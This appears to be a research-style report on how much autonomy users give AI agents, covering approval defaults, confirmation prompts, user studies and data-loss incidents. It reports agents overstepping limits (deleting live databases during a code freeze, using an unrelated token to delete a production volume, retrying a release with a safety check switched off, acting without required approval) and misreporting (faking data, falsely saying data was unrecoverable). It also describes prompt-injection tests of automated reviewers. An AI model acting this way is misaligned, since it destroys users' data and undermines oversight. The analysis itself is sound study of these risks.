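Once automated review is the default, the share of sessions that use it no longer shows what people would choose unprompted. Suppose that of a product's 100 users, 20 would pick automated review whatever the default, 20 would insist on manual approval, and 60 keep whatever the vendor sets. Switching the default from manual approval to automated review would raise the number using automated review from 20 to 80 without changing anyone's preference.

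The earlier data had the same problem in reverse, since some people who answered prompts in early 2026 were only keeping the default. In both periods, the informative users are those who switched from the default mode. The period from March to August, when auto mode was optional, is therefore better evidence about preferences than anything since, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have published how many users turned it on then.

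OpenAI reported that by 30 April, most of the text that models processed in the Codex desktop app inside the company came from sessions in Auto-review mode. This measure gives more weight to long jobs, where approval prompts are most annoying. OpenAI's staff also can't run Codex without its sandbox, so their choices were limited. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of internal users had a rule allowing every command that begins with `python`. One settings file let Codex start an unprotected second copy of itself. Some staff had evidently been looking for ways to avoid prompts before there was a reviewer to handle them.

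The new defaults also distort the measures in earlier sections. Most auto mode sessions would count as full auto-approve, so that share would jump even if users' attitudes hadn't changed. The 97% approval rate could also fall without a change in attitudes, because the people still answering prompts would increasingly be those who chose to keep them. Settings files also become misleading, because they still list the broad rules that Claude Code ignores in auto mode.

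The staggered rollout offers one way to estimate the effect of the default, which reached Individual and Team subscribers on 14 August and Enterprise customers on 28 September. If auto mode use on Enterprise plans rose sharply at the end of September but stayed level elsewhere, most of the rise would be due to the default. Enterprise administrators can override the setting, so the comparison would work only for organisations that left it unchanged. Cursor could similarly compare users who joined just before and just after it changed the default for newcomers. Neither company seems to have published such a comparison.

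Answers to Claude Code's one-time question about switching would also help, since they record an explicit choice. Anthropic would have to split them by the user's existing setting, because the question goes both to people who chose manual approval and to people who chose bypass mode. Those in the first group who say no want to keep deciding for themselves, while those in the second don't want even a model to check.

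## Agents that operate browsers, desktops and email

When a coding agent ruins a file, the developer can usually restore an earlier version, but a user can't take back an email in the same way because the recipient may already have read it. A mistaken purchase falls in between, since the buyer may get the money back but has to spend time on the return.

A single approval tends to cover more outside a code repository. A permission prompt in Claude Code usually shows one command. A user who gives an agent access to a mail account with one click lets it read, answer, forward and delete every message there, unless a further check stops it.

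OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in a web browser, in January 2025. The *Operator System Card* (2025) describes a test before release in which the model did 100 typical tasks, such as purchases and managing email, without safeguards. It made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. The user could have reversed eight of them within minutes, but five were harder to undo or possibly severe, including an email to the wrong person and a medication reminder with the wrong date. At that rate, someone who gave the agent ten tasks a week would get a mistake that was hard to undo about every two weeks. Newer models probably make fewer mistakes.

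### Which actions the agent asks about

The table below draws on OpenAI's documents, Anthropic's announcements and two outside reviews. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five OpenAI and Anthropic products in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission*. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes the safety features of agents on the market, including Comet, a browser from the search company Perplexity.

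| Product | When it asks the user | What the user can change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent, in its own browser | Before purchases, emails and similar actions, if the model recognises them | No permission settings |
| ChatGPT with connected accounts | Before every action that needs permission | No way to approve in advance |
| Claude with connected accounts | Depends on the setting for each tool | Always allow, needs approval, or blocked |
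| Claude Cowork, working on desktop files | Before it gets access to a folder | No way to withdraw access within the app |
| Codex, operating desktop apps | Before it uses an app | The automated reviewer can't answer instead |
| Codex, browsing | Before it visits a new website | The automated reviewer can answer instead |
| Perplexity Comet | Not once the task has started | |

In Claude Code, the program determines when to show a prompt. OpenAI instead trained Operator's model to recognise consequential actions and ask about them, so the user is asked only if the model recognises the action as consequential. On 607 test tasks, it asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. Operator also refused some tasks, such as banking transactions and buying shares. On email sites, it paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page, which OpenAI calls watch mode. OpenAI kept these safeguards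 when it moved Operator to the newer o3 model.

ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, added research tools and a terminal to Operator's browser. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the model asked for confirmation in 91% of the cases where it should have, a figure OpenAI considers an underestimate. The rate was 99.9% or 100% for financial transactions, high-stakes messages and changes to who can open a document.

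OpenAI wrote that confirmations reduced the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. It didn't explain the calculation, but the figure is close to the share of risky actions the model asked about. If the figure comes from that share, OpenAI counted every question as a prevented mistake. A question only prevents a mistake if the user answers correctly, and in Yan's experiment with a simulated day of agent actions, people often approved things that nobody had asked for. The real reduction was therefore probably smaller than 90%.

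The rules for ChatGPT agent mostly apply to completing actions rather than viewing information. Michael and Roesner found that it opened Gmail in its own browser without asking permission, while ChatGPT needed permission to access Gmail through a connected account. Yet most respondents to a survey by Salerno and colleagues said they never approve email access in advance.

Users can also schedule ChatGPT agent to repeat a task, according to OpenAI, and there may be nobody at the screen to answer a question when it runs. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, the agent can sometimes go ahead when it asks for feedback and gets none, but the entry doesn't list the cases.

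In Codex, OpenAI sends requests to operate a desktop app to the user, even when the automated reviewer handles other requests. This rule is stricter than the one for websites, but the user still approves an app rather than a specific action. Approving a mail app is a bit like saving an allow rule for `python`, since the agent could then take actions ranging from harmless to irreversible.

### Anthropic's apps and automated review

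In the Claude chatbot, users choose "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each tool. Michael and Roesner selected "Needs approval", but Claude created an email draft without asking them. The browser's record marked the action as not needing approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their request. A draft does no harm until someone sends it, but a user who had picked that setting would expect to be asked, and the only stricter option was to block the tool entirely.

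Claude Cowork's folder permissions didn't carry over to new sessions, but they still applied when a user returned to an old session, even much later. As far as Michael and Roesner could tell, users could permanently revoke them only through the operating system's own controls or by uninstalling the app.

In October 2026, Anthropic decided to make auto mode the default in most Claude apps, replacing a system in which it was already somewhat unclear who approved what. A reasonable argument for the change is that a user who chooses "Always allow" for a mail tool has no later check, while the automated reviewer looks at actions individually.

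The evidence for the feature comes mostly from programming, though. Anthropic says it first tested the feature internally and with outside attackers, but its published figures cover only Claude Code. The closest thing to a test on browser tasks is one Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. It covered 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions try to make an agent leak data, commit fraud or the like, with ten attempts at each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's Auto-review.

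Trajectory Labs built its own browser connection for the test, so the results don't reflect the protections in the companies' own browser extensions. The test also didn't measure how often the reviewer would allow an action based on an honest misunderstanding, such as sending a message to the wrong person named Anna.

Perplexity did not share OpenAI's early caution. The 2025 AI Agent Index rated Comet the most autonomous of the agents it covers and found no safety evaluation specific to it. Perplexity released Comet to the public in October 2025, and Anthropic's and Google's agents for Chrome followed, according to *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026). Neither Google nor Perplexity appears to have published a figure comparable to OpenAI's 91%.

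### How often people step in

People who haven't used such agents much tend to want a say in the agents' decisions. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), researchers asked people about an agent that would handle their household energy choices. All at first preferred one that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission, though some could imagine giving it more independence as they came to trust it.

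Records of real tasks are scarcer. Huq, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recruited 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an agent. Ten tasks were the same for everyone, and participants chose the other ten themselves. They could pause the agent, take over, or hand control back.

| | Standard tasks | Participants' own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Average steps by the agent | 7.1 | 6.1 |
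| Average steps by the person | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| Person's share of steps | 18% | 13% |
| Person's share of the time | 20% | 16% |

*CowPilot* (Ou, Huq and Wang, 2025) reported similar results from an earlier test of the same software on five websites, where people took 15.2% of the steps and 95% of tasks succeeded. The averages in the table imply about 500 human steps across the 400 tasks, but Huq and colleagues also give a total of 1,476, which may include pausing and resuming.

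Participants stepped in to correct errors, handle things the agent couldn't, such as drop-down menus, and add preferences they hadn't mentioned. Someone who asked for toothpaste might think of the brand only after seeing the agent pick the wrong one, so approving in advance wouldn't work well for them. Some participants also stopped the agent before it could do something irreversible.

Huq and colleagues sorted the 20 participants into four styles. Hands-off users rarely intervened, collaborative users made short corrections and returned control, hands-on users intervened often, and takeover users stepped in late and finished the job themselves. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, and the groups here average only five people. The styles plausibly describe these participants, but the study can't show how common each one is.

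The data also can't show much about approving risky actions. About 58% of the tasks participants chose themselves were searches for information, and fewer than 5% involved buying or using a product or service. Someone who lets an agent look up the price of a car without interfering might not let it buy one.

Other studies of these products are small or use hypothetical scenarios. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people use Operator and Manus, another general-purpose agent. Participants were generally impressed, but the agents often didn't work as they expected. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 205 people what data they would let an agent use in hypothetical scenarios. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (2026) followed a single low-vision expert using Comet.

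### Where to put the questions

An agent can ask the user to check its work at a few well-chosen points instead of at every step or only at the end. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) first had eight people use three existing agents for jobs such as planning a trip and filling an online shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but they didn't want to check everything either. One said of checking each step, "I'd rather do it myself".

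When the result was wrong, participants usually went through the agent's steps from the start, found the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected time this takes. Each check takes a few seconds, and the time it saves depends on how likely the agent is to have gone wrong since the last check and how much work would need redoing.

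In the shopping task, the agent adds items in eight steps, each taking 20 seconds and succeeding 87.5% of the time, so the chance that all eight are right is 0.875⁸, or about 34%. If the agent goes wrong at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent redoes steps 2 to 8, which takes 140 seconds. If the user checks after step 4, it redoes only steps 2 to 4, which takes 60 seconds. But if the error comes at step 7, checking after step 4 saves no time.

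Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's checks with a single check at the end. Each of 48 participants did seven trials in a simulated environment, covering shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The researchers planted an error in six of the seven trials.

| | Check at the end | Checks placed by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 264.7 seconds | 228.9 seconds |
| Participants who preferred it | 7 | 39 |

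Two participants had no preference. The model's checks cut the time by 13.5% overall and by about 29% when the error came early, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Each check also took 38% less time because there was less to look back over. Most participants (77%) disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

The experiment is good evidence that people don't mind being asked questions at sensible moments, but weaker evidence about how often they would want them in real use. Participants met an error in nearly every trial, which probably made checks more welcome. At a success rate of 99% per step, the eight-step shopping task would succeed 92% of the time, and checks in the middle would rarely be worth the interruption. Participants in the first study were also fine with fewer checks when the agent was accurate. The experiment didn't include a version in which people approved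 every step, so it can't show how much of that work they would accept.

The model has a more basic problem with email and purchases, because it accounts only for time and assumes the agent can redo a faulty step. An email sent to the wrong person can't be taken back. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest requiring checks before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. OpenAI trained Operator to do something similar.

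### What people give personal agents

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It appeared in November 2025, first under other names, and by August 2026 had more than 370,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub. It can work with files, email, calendars and web services, and can add abilities by installing extensions or changing its own code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) explains that this requires account credentials, access to local files and often third-party plugins. People have used such agents to control their homes and trade shares.

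OpenClaw's own security guidance recommends accepting instructions only from approved contacts and limiting the riskiest tools, such as running commands and controlling the browser, to trusted agents, according to *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026). The gateway, which receives instructions, should normally be reachable only from the same computer, but *ASTELD* (2026) cites checks from late March 2026 that found about 500,000 installations reachable from the internet. More than 15,000 of these (3%) had known flaws that would let an outsider run commands.

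These numbers show how widely people have exposed the agent, but not how much autonomy they meant to grant. Some chose to make the gateway reachable, while others misconfigured it or put it on a rented server without realising that this exposed it. A scan also counts installations instead of people, and it counts an abandoned experiment the same as a busy agent connected to someone's bank.

*Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses in security reports about OpenClaw. The largest class, at 35.3%, was access, which includes exposed gateways, weak login checks, permissive defaults, and agents that exceeded their intended permissions. Attacks through hidden instructions and similar tricks made up 16.7%. Because some defaults are permissive, users can grant broad access without changing any settings.

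The largest study of OpenClaw's users, *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), collected about 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from the first months of 2026 and used a language model to identify and classify 73,093 first-person accounts. Users' concerns were disproportionately about the conditions they set around a task, including what the agent could access, what it cost, how they had installed it and when it had to ask. Users usually reported getting what they wanted when they described what the agent delivered, but mostly reported not getting it when they described supervising the agent.

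People are more likely to post about supervision when something has gone wrong, so the second result probably overstates how badly supervision goes. The model's labels also matched those of human coders better on common categories than on rare ones. Still, the posts support the idea that users give their main approval to an always-on agent during setup. Someone who connects a mailbox and a calendar has already made most of the decisions that a coding agent's user would make one prompt at a time.

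### Whether the pattern from coding holds

Many users of coding agents moved away from manual approval when it was still the default, and their settings files record the change. Browser agents offer few comparable choices. Users can't turn off ChatGPT agent's questions, and Comet doesn't ask any, so usage of either product mainly reflects the company's decisions. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) notes that there is little evidence on which environments agents can reach or how restricted those environments are.

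OpenClaw users come closest to choosing freely how much autonomy to grant, and large numbers of them have granted broad standing access. But they sought out an agent that acts on its own, and some are developers who were already used to coding agents. Someone who uses an agent in Chrome to book one holiday a year may behave quite differently.

Yan's experiment suggests that approval prompts only partly protect people outside the software industry when private messages and small purchases are at stake, at least in a simulation. It is harder to tell whether they would also stop using the prompts, because participants faced them for only one simulated day.

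Anthropic could answer part of the question from its own records. Until late October 2026, users of the Claude chatbot chose between "Always allow" and "Needs approval" for each tool. If many users always allowed Claude to read their mail but few always allowed it to send mail, that would be good evidence that people still want to approve each step they can't undo. If about as many always allowed sending as reading, the habit of approving in advance would probably have spread well beyond code.

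## Deleted data and destructive commands: the reported cases and how common they are

Stories about agents destroying data are probably the best-known evidence on agent autonomy, but they often leave out how much autonomy the user had granted. A post saying that an agent deleted a database doesn't show whether the program asked first and somebody said yes. Five questions make the cases easier to compare:

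- Did the program show a permission prompt for the harmful action?
- Had the user switched prompts off, or had a saved rule or default setting done it for them?
- How did the agent get access to what it damaged?
- Could anyone undo the loss?
- Who reported it, and did anyone else involved confirm it?

### Replit and the code freeze

Replit makes an agent that builds an app from a user's descriptions and runs it on Replit's servers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, the community he founded for people in the business-software industry. On 17 July, his eighth day, he complained on X that the agent was covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, according to TechTarget. He also put the project under a freeze, under which the agent was to change nothing. In its account of the incident, SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters.

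During the freeze, some of the agent's database queries came back empty, and it then ran commands that deleted the live database. The database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version, but he tried anyway and got the data back.

None of the accounts mentions a permission prompt, and nothing suggests that Lemkin had turned prompts off. Fortune (2025) reports that he had instructed the agent not to proceed without human approval. This was close to step-by-step approval, but he had asked for it only in the conversation, so it depended on the model complying. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze and no mode in which a user could discuss plans without risking changes to the project.

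Replit kept test data and live data in a single database, so by default an agent that could test the app could also delete its customers' records. SaaStr says it had never imagined that test and live data shared a database.

Most of the evidence for the order of events comes from Lemkin's posts, which included what appeared to be screenshots of his chat. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the live database and wrote that this should never be possible. The agent's own explanation, that it had "panicked", is much weaker evidence, because a model asked to explain a mistake writes something plausible that may not match what led to the command.

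### PocketOS and a token from another job

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, its founder, Jer Crane, had Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describe what followed. Abdelwahab works for Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The two men had opposite interests in the dispute, but their accounts fit together on the main steps:

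1. The agent ran into a problem with login credentials and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway.
2. It found an API token, a string that works as a password for programs, in a file on the user's machine.
3. It used the token to send Railway one request to delete the volume, which held the live database.
4. Railway's system carried out the request at once, without asking for confirmation.

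Crane writes that the deletion took nine seconds. It also removed the recent backups, because Railway stored them in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, and put PocketOS back online from a three-month-old backup. Railway recovered the newer data within days.

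Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway offered tokens with limited permissions. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and he writes that all Railway tokens had full powers. Abdelwahab replies that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project, but concedes that the creation process didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest path led to a token with access to the whole account. In both versions, the token could do far more than managing domains required, and nobody at PocketOS knew.

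Crane's complaint that there was "no confirmation step" refers to Railway's system. He doesn't say which run mode Cursor was in or whether anyone saw the command before it ran. It is therefore unclear, even in the best-documented deletion of 2026, whether Cursor ran the command without requesting approval or somebody clicked Run.

An approval prompt might not have saved the database. The user would have seen a `curl` command containing the word `volumeDelete` and a long identifier. A careful reader would have noticed the deletion, but the identifier didn't show that the volume was live, and the agent was supposed to be working in staging. To refuse, the user would have had to know that the job didn't call for deleting anything.

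In Claude Code, an allow rule for `curl` would let such a request through without a prompt. UpGuard found this rule in about a fifth of the settings files it collected. Under the standard Codex preset, the same request would need approval because it uses the network. Neither setting would have stopped the agent from reading the token, since reading files in a project normally needs no approval.

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it, and it replied with a list of rules it had broken. Futurism warns that his account relies heavily on this explanation. One of the rules it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, the version-control program, but the agent hadn't run any. The evidence for the token and the request to delete the volume is stronger, since Railway confirmed both.

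### Overeager behaviour

Anthropic keeps an internal log of cases in which its staff's agents went beyond what the user had authorised while pursuing the user's goal. Among the logged cases, one agent deleted branches on a shared server after misreading an instruction, another uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic adapted several other examples from the log to explain what its automated reviewer should block.

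| The job | What the agent did | Why it went too far |
|---|---|---|
| A user said "cancel my job" | Picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | The job might have belonged to someone else |
| A task ran into a login error | Searched settings files for other tokens | Those tokens may have been for different work |
| The agent wanted to share a script for debugging | Prepared to post it on GitHub's public-facing sharing service | The user may have considered it confidential |
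| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with the check switched off | The release could have affected shared systems |

Each of these could pass for sensible problem-solving, so they are hard to catch in a prompt. The command relates to the task, and only a user who remembers exactly what they authorised can see that it goes further. In the first row, the user would also have to know the name of the right job.

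Anthropic distinguishes overeager behaviour from honest mistakes, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. The PocketOS case seems to involve both. The agent searched for a token and used it for another purpose, which matches the second row of the table almost exactly. If its later explanation is right, it also mistook the volume for part of the staging environment. Limiting what the token could do would have helped with either problem, while a clearer instruction about staging might have prevented only the mistake.

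The same pattern appears in actions that Anthropic's reviewer stopped. Anthropic reports that when an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another long session, it tried to shut down processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. Anthropic chose these examples to support its new default, so they show what the reviewer can catch but not how often such actions happen. Few users have accounts that could do damage on that scale.

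### Failures of approval and failures of reach

A failure of approval means the program never asked a person, or the person said yes to something they would have refused if they had understood it. A failure of reach means the agent had access it didn't need for the job. A single case can involve both.

| Case | Did anyone get a prompt? | Where the access came from | Could anyone undo it? | Who reported it |
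|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | None reported, and the user had forbidden changes in the chat | Built into the product | Yes, the user restored the data | Lemkin, confirmed by Replit |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Not stated | A token in an unrelated file | Yes, by Railway | Crane, confirmed by Railway |
| A Cursor user's database, June 2026 | No, according to the user, whose setting had changed | Not stated | Not stated | The user alone |
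| Anthropic, shared branches | Not stated | Probably the engineer's own login | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, uploaded token | Not stated | The engineer's own token | Not stated | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, mass shutdown | No, the automated reviewer blocked it | A staff session with wide access | Nothing to undo | Anthropic |

The third row is the forum complaint from the section on automated reviewers. A user who wanted to approve commands himself wrote that his editor had started running them without asking. This is the clearest failure of approval in the table, but it has the least support because nobody else has confirmed it.

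Approval also failed at SaaStr, where the user wanted to decide but the product gave him no way to enforce that. The agent had too much access as well, because building an app doesn't require write access to the live records. The PocketOS agent certainly had too much access. Limiting access would have been harder for the branches at Anthropic. An agent that pushes code needs some access to the shared server, and the same login may also be able to delete things there, so a person or a system still has to judge each deletion.

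There is no documented case, among the three losses outside Anthropic, of a person reading the destructive command and approving it. This doesn't show that such approvals are rare, because people who approved a deletion have less reason to post angrily about it, and their posts are less likely to go viral. An uninformative prompt was part of the cause in about one in nine of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*.

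Other widely repeated stories may all be true, but the table omits them because they lack the detail to answer enough of the five questions. Crane gives several only a sentence each, including one about a user who lost a dissertation while asking Cursor to find duplicate articles. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) mentions an agent that went from a warning about a database's structure to deleting 87 tables. The 2026 break-ins by laboratories' test agents don't show how much autonomy users grant, because those agents were running in the laboratories' evaluations and no user had chosen their permissions.

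### What 6.3% and 2.4% measure

Individual cases can't show whether approving each action makes a serious loss less likely. Anthropic has published a relevant comparison, which favours automated review.

It starts with Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, taken only from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded each session from 0 to 10 on harm and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A harm score of 0 meant something easily reversed in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file; 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from its database; and 10 meant irreversible harm to a whole company.

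Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of level 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly requested. Anthropic says the gap held at every severity level it tested.

The 6.3% covers only manually approved sessions that the safety systems had already flagged as suspicious, so it doesn't mean that one in 16 of all manually approved sessions ends in damage to a live system. If the systems flag one session in 1,000, 6.3% of those is about one session in 16,000. If they flag one in 100, it is about one in 1,600. Anthropic hasn't published the share it flags, and harmful sessions that the systems missed would raise the rate in either case.

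Flagging also affects the comparison between the two modes. The following numbers are invented, apart from the percentages.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share of flagged sessions with serious unrequested harm | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 72 |

In this example, auto mode has the lower percentage but slightly more harm. This happens whenever the systems flag auto mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones. They might do so because a session that runs longer without interruption contains more actions, and so more chances to trigger a flag. The reviewer's mistaken blocks might also attract flags, which would add harmless sessions to the auto mode total and lower its percentage. If the systems flag both modes equally often, auto mode prevents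 more than half of the harm.

Users also chose their own mode, since auto mode was optional in May and June. Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems by hand. Developers who followed that advice would have kept manual approval for sessions in which a mistake could reach level 7 and used auto mode for the rest. Manual approval would then look more dangerous because people used it for riskier work. Randomly assigning the mode would remove this problem, and Anthropic could try it on noncritical work with its own staff or with customers who agree.

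The 2.4% may be too low because of how actions are graded. A model decides whether an action counts by judging what the user asked for, which is the judgement Anthropic's reviewer most often gets wrong. If the reviewer mistakes a vague instruction for permission to overwrite a branch and the grading model interprets it the same way, the grading model will record the action as requested and leave the session out of the 2.4%. This error would lower the rate less for manual sessions, since the person approving the command may have interpreted the instruction differently.

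The number of sessions behind the two percentages is also unclear. If each mode had 200 flagged sessions, the percentages would mean about 13 harmful sessions against 5, a gap that chance could plausibly produce. Chance would not be a plausible explanation for the same percentages if each mode had several thousand flagged sessions.

The figures suggest that manual approval does not reliably prevent serious harm. Some of these sessions ended with damage to live systems that nobody had explicitly asked for, even though a person had been answering prompts. Similarly, the paid testers in the experiment approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. But some of the harmful actions may never have produced a prompt, because a session with manual approval can still include saved allow rules.

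Anthropic's comparison also leaves out bypass mode, although a quarter of interactive sessions in June started in it. Users in that mode have neither a reviewer nor prompts, so a figure for them would show the combined effect of the two checks. That figure would need the same caution, because people who isolate their agents in a container can use bypass mode without much risk.

### Irreversible actions and counts of incidents

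Anthropic also estimated how often agents take irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In its sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API, 0.8% (about 8,000) appeared to be irreversible.

Most of those 8,000 irreversible actions were probably what the user wanted. A company that builds an agent to answer customers expects it to send emails, and every email counts as irreversible, whether it is right or wrong. So the figure is a rough guide to how often a mistake would be permanent, but it doesn't measure how often agents make mistakes.

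At a rate of 0.8%, an agent making 40 tool calls per job would take about one irreversible action every three jobs. These actions will be spread unevenly, because an agent that sends reminders will take many and an agent that edits code in a folder may take none. Nearly half the calls in the sample came from software engineering, where version control makes most edits reversible.

Claude judged each call from the surrounding text, but reversibility often depends on things outside that text. In the PocketOS case, Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent, and Crane believed for more than a day that his data might be gone, but Railway then recovered it. An action can also look reversible when it isn't, as when an agent overwrites a file that the user wrongly believed had a backup. Some of the irreversible actions may have happened only in tests.

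Collections of incidents can't be used to calculate how often agents delete data. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI systems, has a single entry for PocketOS (number 1469, based on three reports), even though the nine-second deletion disrupted many rental companies. A lost folder that nobody writes about isn't counted. The total also rises with the number of agents in use and with journalists' interest in them. Collections of bug reports have much the same weakness.

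OpenAI's pre-release test of Operator does allow a rate to be calculated, since it covered 100 tasks, but the model ran without safeguards and is now more than a year out of date. Measuring how common the problem is with today's coding agents would require the rate of serious unrequested damage per 1,000 ordinary sessions, split by approval setting and by whether the agent could reach live systems. Vendors could estimate this by grading a random sample of sessions as Anthropic graded the flagged ones. They would need a large sample if the true rate is one in many thousands, which may be why Anthropic started with flagged sessions.

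### Whether mishaps make users more careful

After the deletion, SaaStr advised companies to keep such tools for prototypes and less important applications. Lemkin still went on using Replit, and a later SaaStr post describes building more than ten live apps with AI agents over 125 days. People had used those apps over 750,000 times by the time of the post. Replit had by then separated test data from live data, which lowered the risk, but his continued use suggests that the loss didn't outweigh the benefits for him.

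Lemkin told Fortune that if he had known more about how such models mislead people, "the same things would have happened", but he would have challenged the agent's false account of the damage. This is a reason to check an agent's statements against the system itself, for instance by trying the restore function, but not to approve each command, which Replit hadn't let him do anyway.

The Cursor user who reported losing a database insisted on approving commands afterwards, but he had wanted to approve them before the loss too. Neither man changed from a relaxed user to a strict one.

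Surveys provide little evidence of whether incidents make users more careful. In the one by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents approved actions without close review more often than the others, but one practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues became more careful after reading horror stories. A vendor could find out which reaction is more common by comparing the same users' settings before and after a serious loss. Publicity seems to have had little effect on how much autonomy users grant overall. According to Anthropic, the share of Claude Code users with standing permission for shell commands was still growing in June 2026, two months after PocketOS was in the news, though it might have grown faster without the news.

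In a survey of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders at large organisations by the security company Rubrik, 86% expected agents to outpace their organisation's safeguards within a year, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. About as many said that agents needed more manual oversight than the effort they saved. Rubrik sells protection against such problems, and the survey recorded opinions, not what these leaders let their staff's agents do.

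### How vendors responded

Vendors have changed their products more visibly. Replit said within days that it would separate test databases from live ones. SFist (2025) reports that Masad also offered Lemkin a refund, and Replit promised a mode for planning without changing code. SaaStr welcomed the changes but noted that the planning mode still wouldn't enforce a code freeze, because a user who left that mode would again have to rely on the agent to follow instructions.

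Replit's existing backups mattered as much as the new features. The Stack quotes Masad as saying that users could restore a whole project with one click. The agent had told Lemkin the opposite, apparently because it had no access to the relevant Replit documentation. Replit has since given it access.

Railway changed the system that had carried out the agent's request only after Crane's post had spread widely. Its web dashboard already gave users 48 hours to undo the deletion of a volume, but deletions requested by programs took effect immediately. Railway now allows 48 hours to undo those too, and it also delays the deletion of backups. The difference was already known. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support site, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and an employee replied that the 48 hours applied only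 to the dashboard. The thread doesn't attribute that deletion to an agent, so people and ordinary scripts may have been losing volumes the same way.

Crane had instead asked that every destructive request require a confirmation that an agent can't give, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. This would restore human approval at the few points where it matters most, and make the company that holds the data responsible for it, rather than the company that makes the agent. It would work with any agent in any mode.

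Programs have sent Railway deletion requests for years with nobody present, such as to clean up after automated tests. Abdelwahab describes this as the contract that those programs rely on, and a compulsory text message would break it. A delay leaves them working. It also protects a user who wasn't watching, or who clicked yes without reading, if someone notices within 48 hours. The live service still goes down until someone restores the data, and a delay doesn't help with a leaked password or an email already sent. For deletions, a delay seems the better general rule, with confirmation as an option for customers who don't use scripts.

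Railway also built approval into its own agent, which collects destructive changes for the user to review before they take effect. For outside agents, Abdelwahab recommends a new connection with short-lived logins that cover only the projects the user picks. He writes that an agent using it can't go rogue because the set of tools is fixed in advance. That claim is too strong, since an agent can still misuse a permitted tool on a permitted project. The connection also doesn't help while old tokens with full access remain in files where an agent can find them, as happened at PocketOS.

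Since version 6.15, Prisma's database management tool has blocked the most destructive commands when it detects that an agent is running them, until a person explicitly consents. Earlier versions offered to reset the whole database and needed only a `y` in reply. Prisma says that a better warning isn't enough, and Madden argues that these losses are failures of tools more than of agents. Prisma has a commercial interest in this view, since it has a new version to sell. Its safeguard also works only if the tool detects the agent, and PocketOS's agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by sending a request directly.

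Anthropic has responded by improving its reviewer. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, the reviewer is now shown which ones before the command runs. It also checks whether a destination is public before code goes there. It never approves sending secrets outside the organisation, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

The one measured result for this work concerns deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems for safety, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic never saw, so memorising the answers doesn't fully explain the gain. Anthropic hasn't reported whether the reviewer now also misses fewer overeager actions, which looked the most like ordinary work.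 It missed 17% of those in March.

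## Why people stop approving each step, and whether the reasons extend to higher stakes

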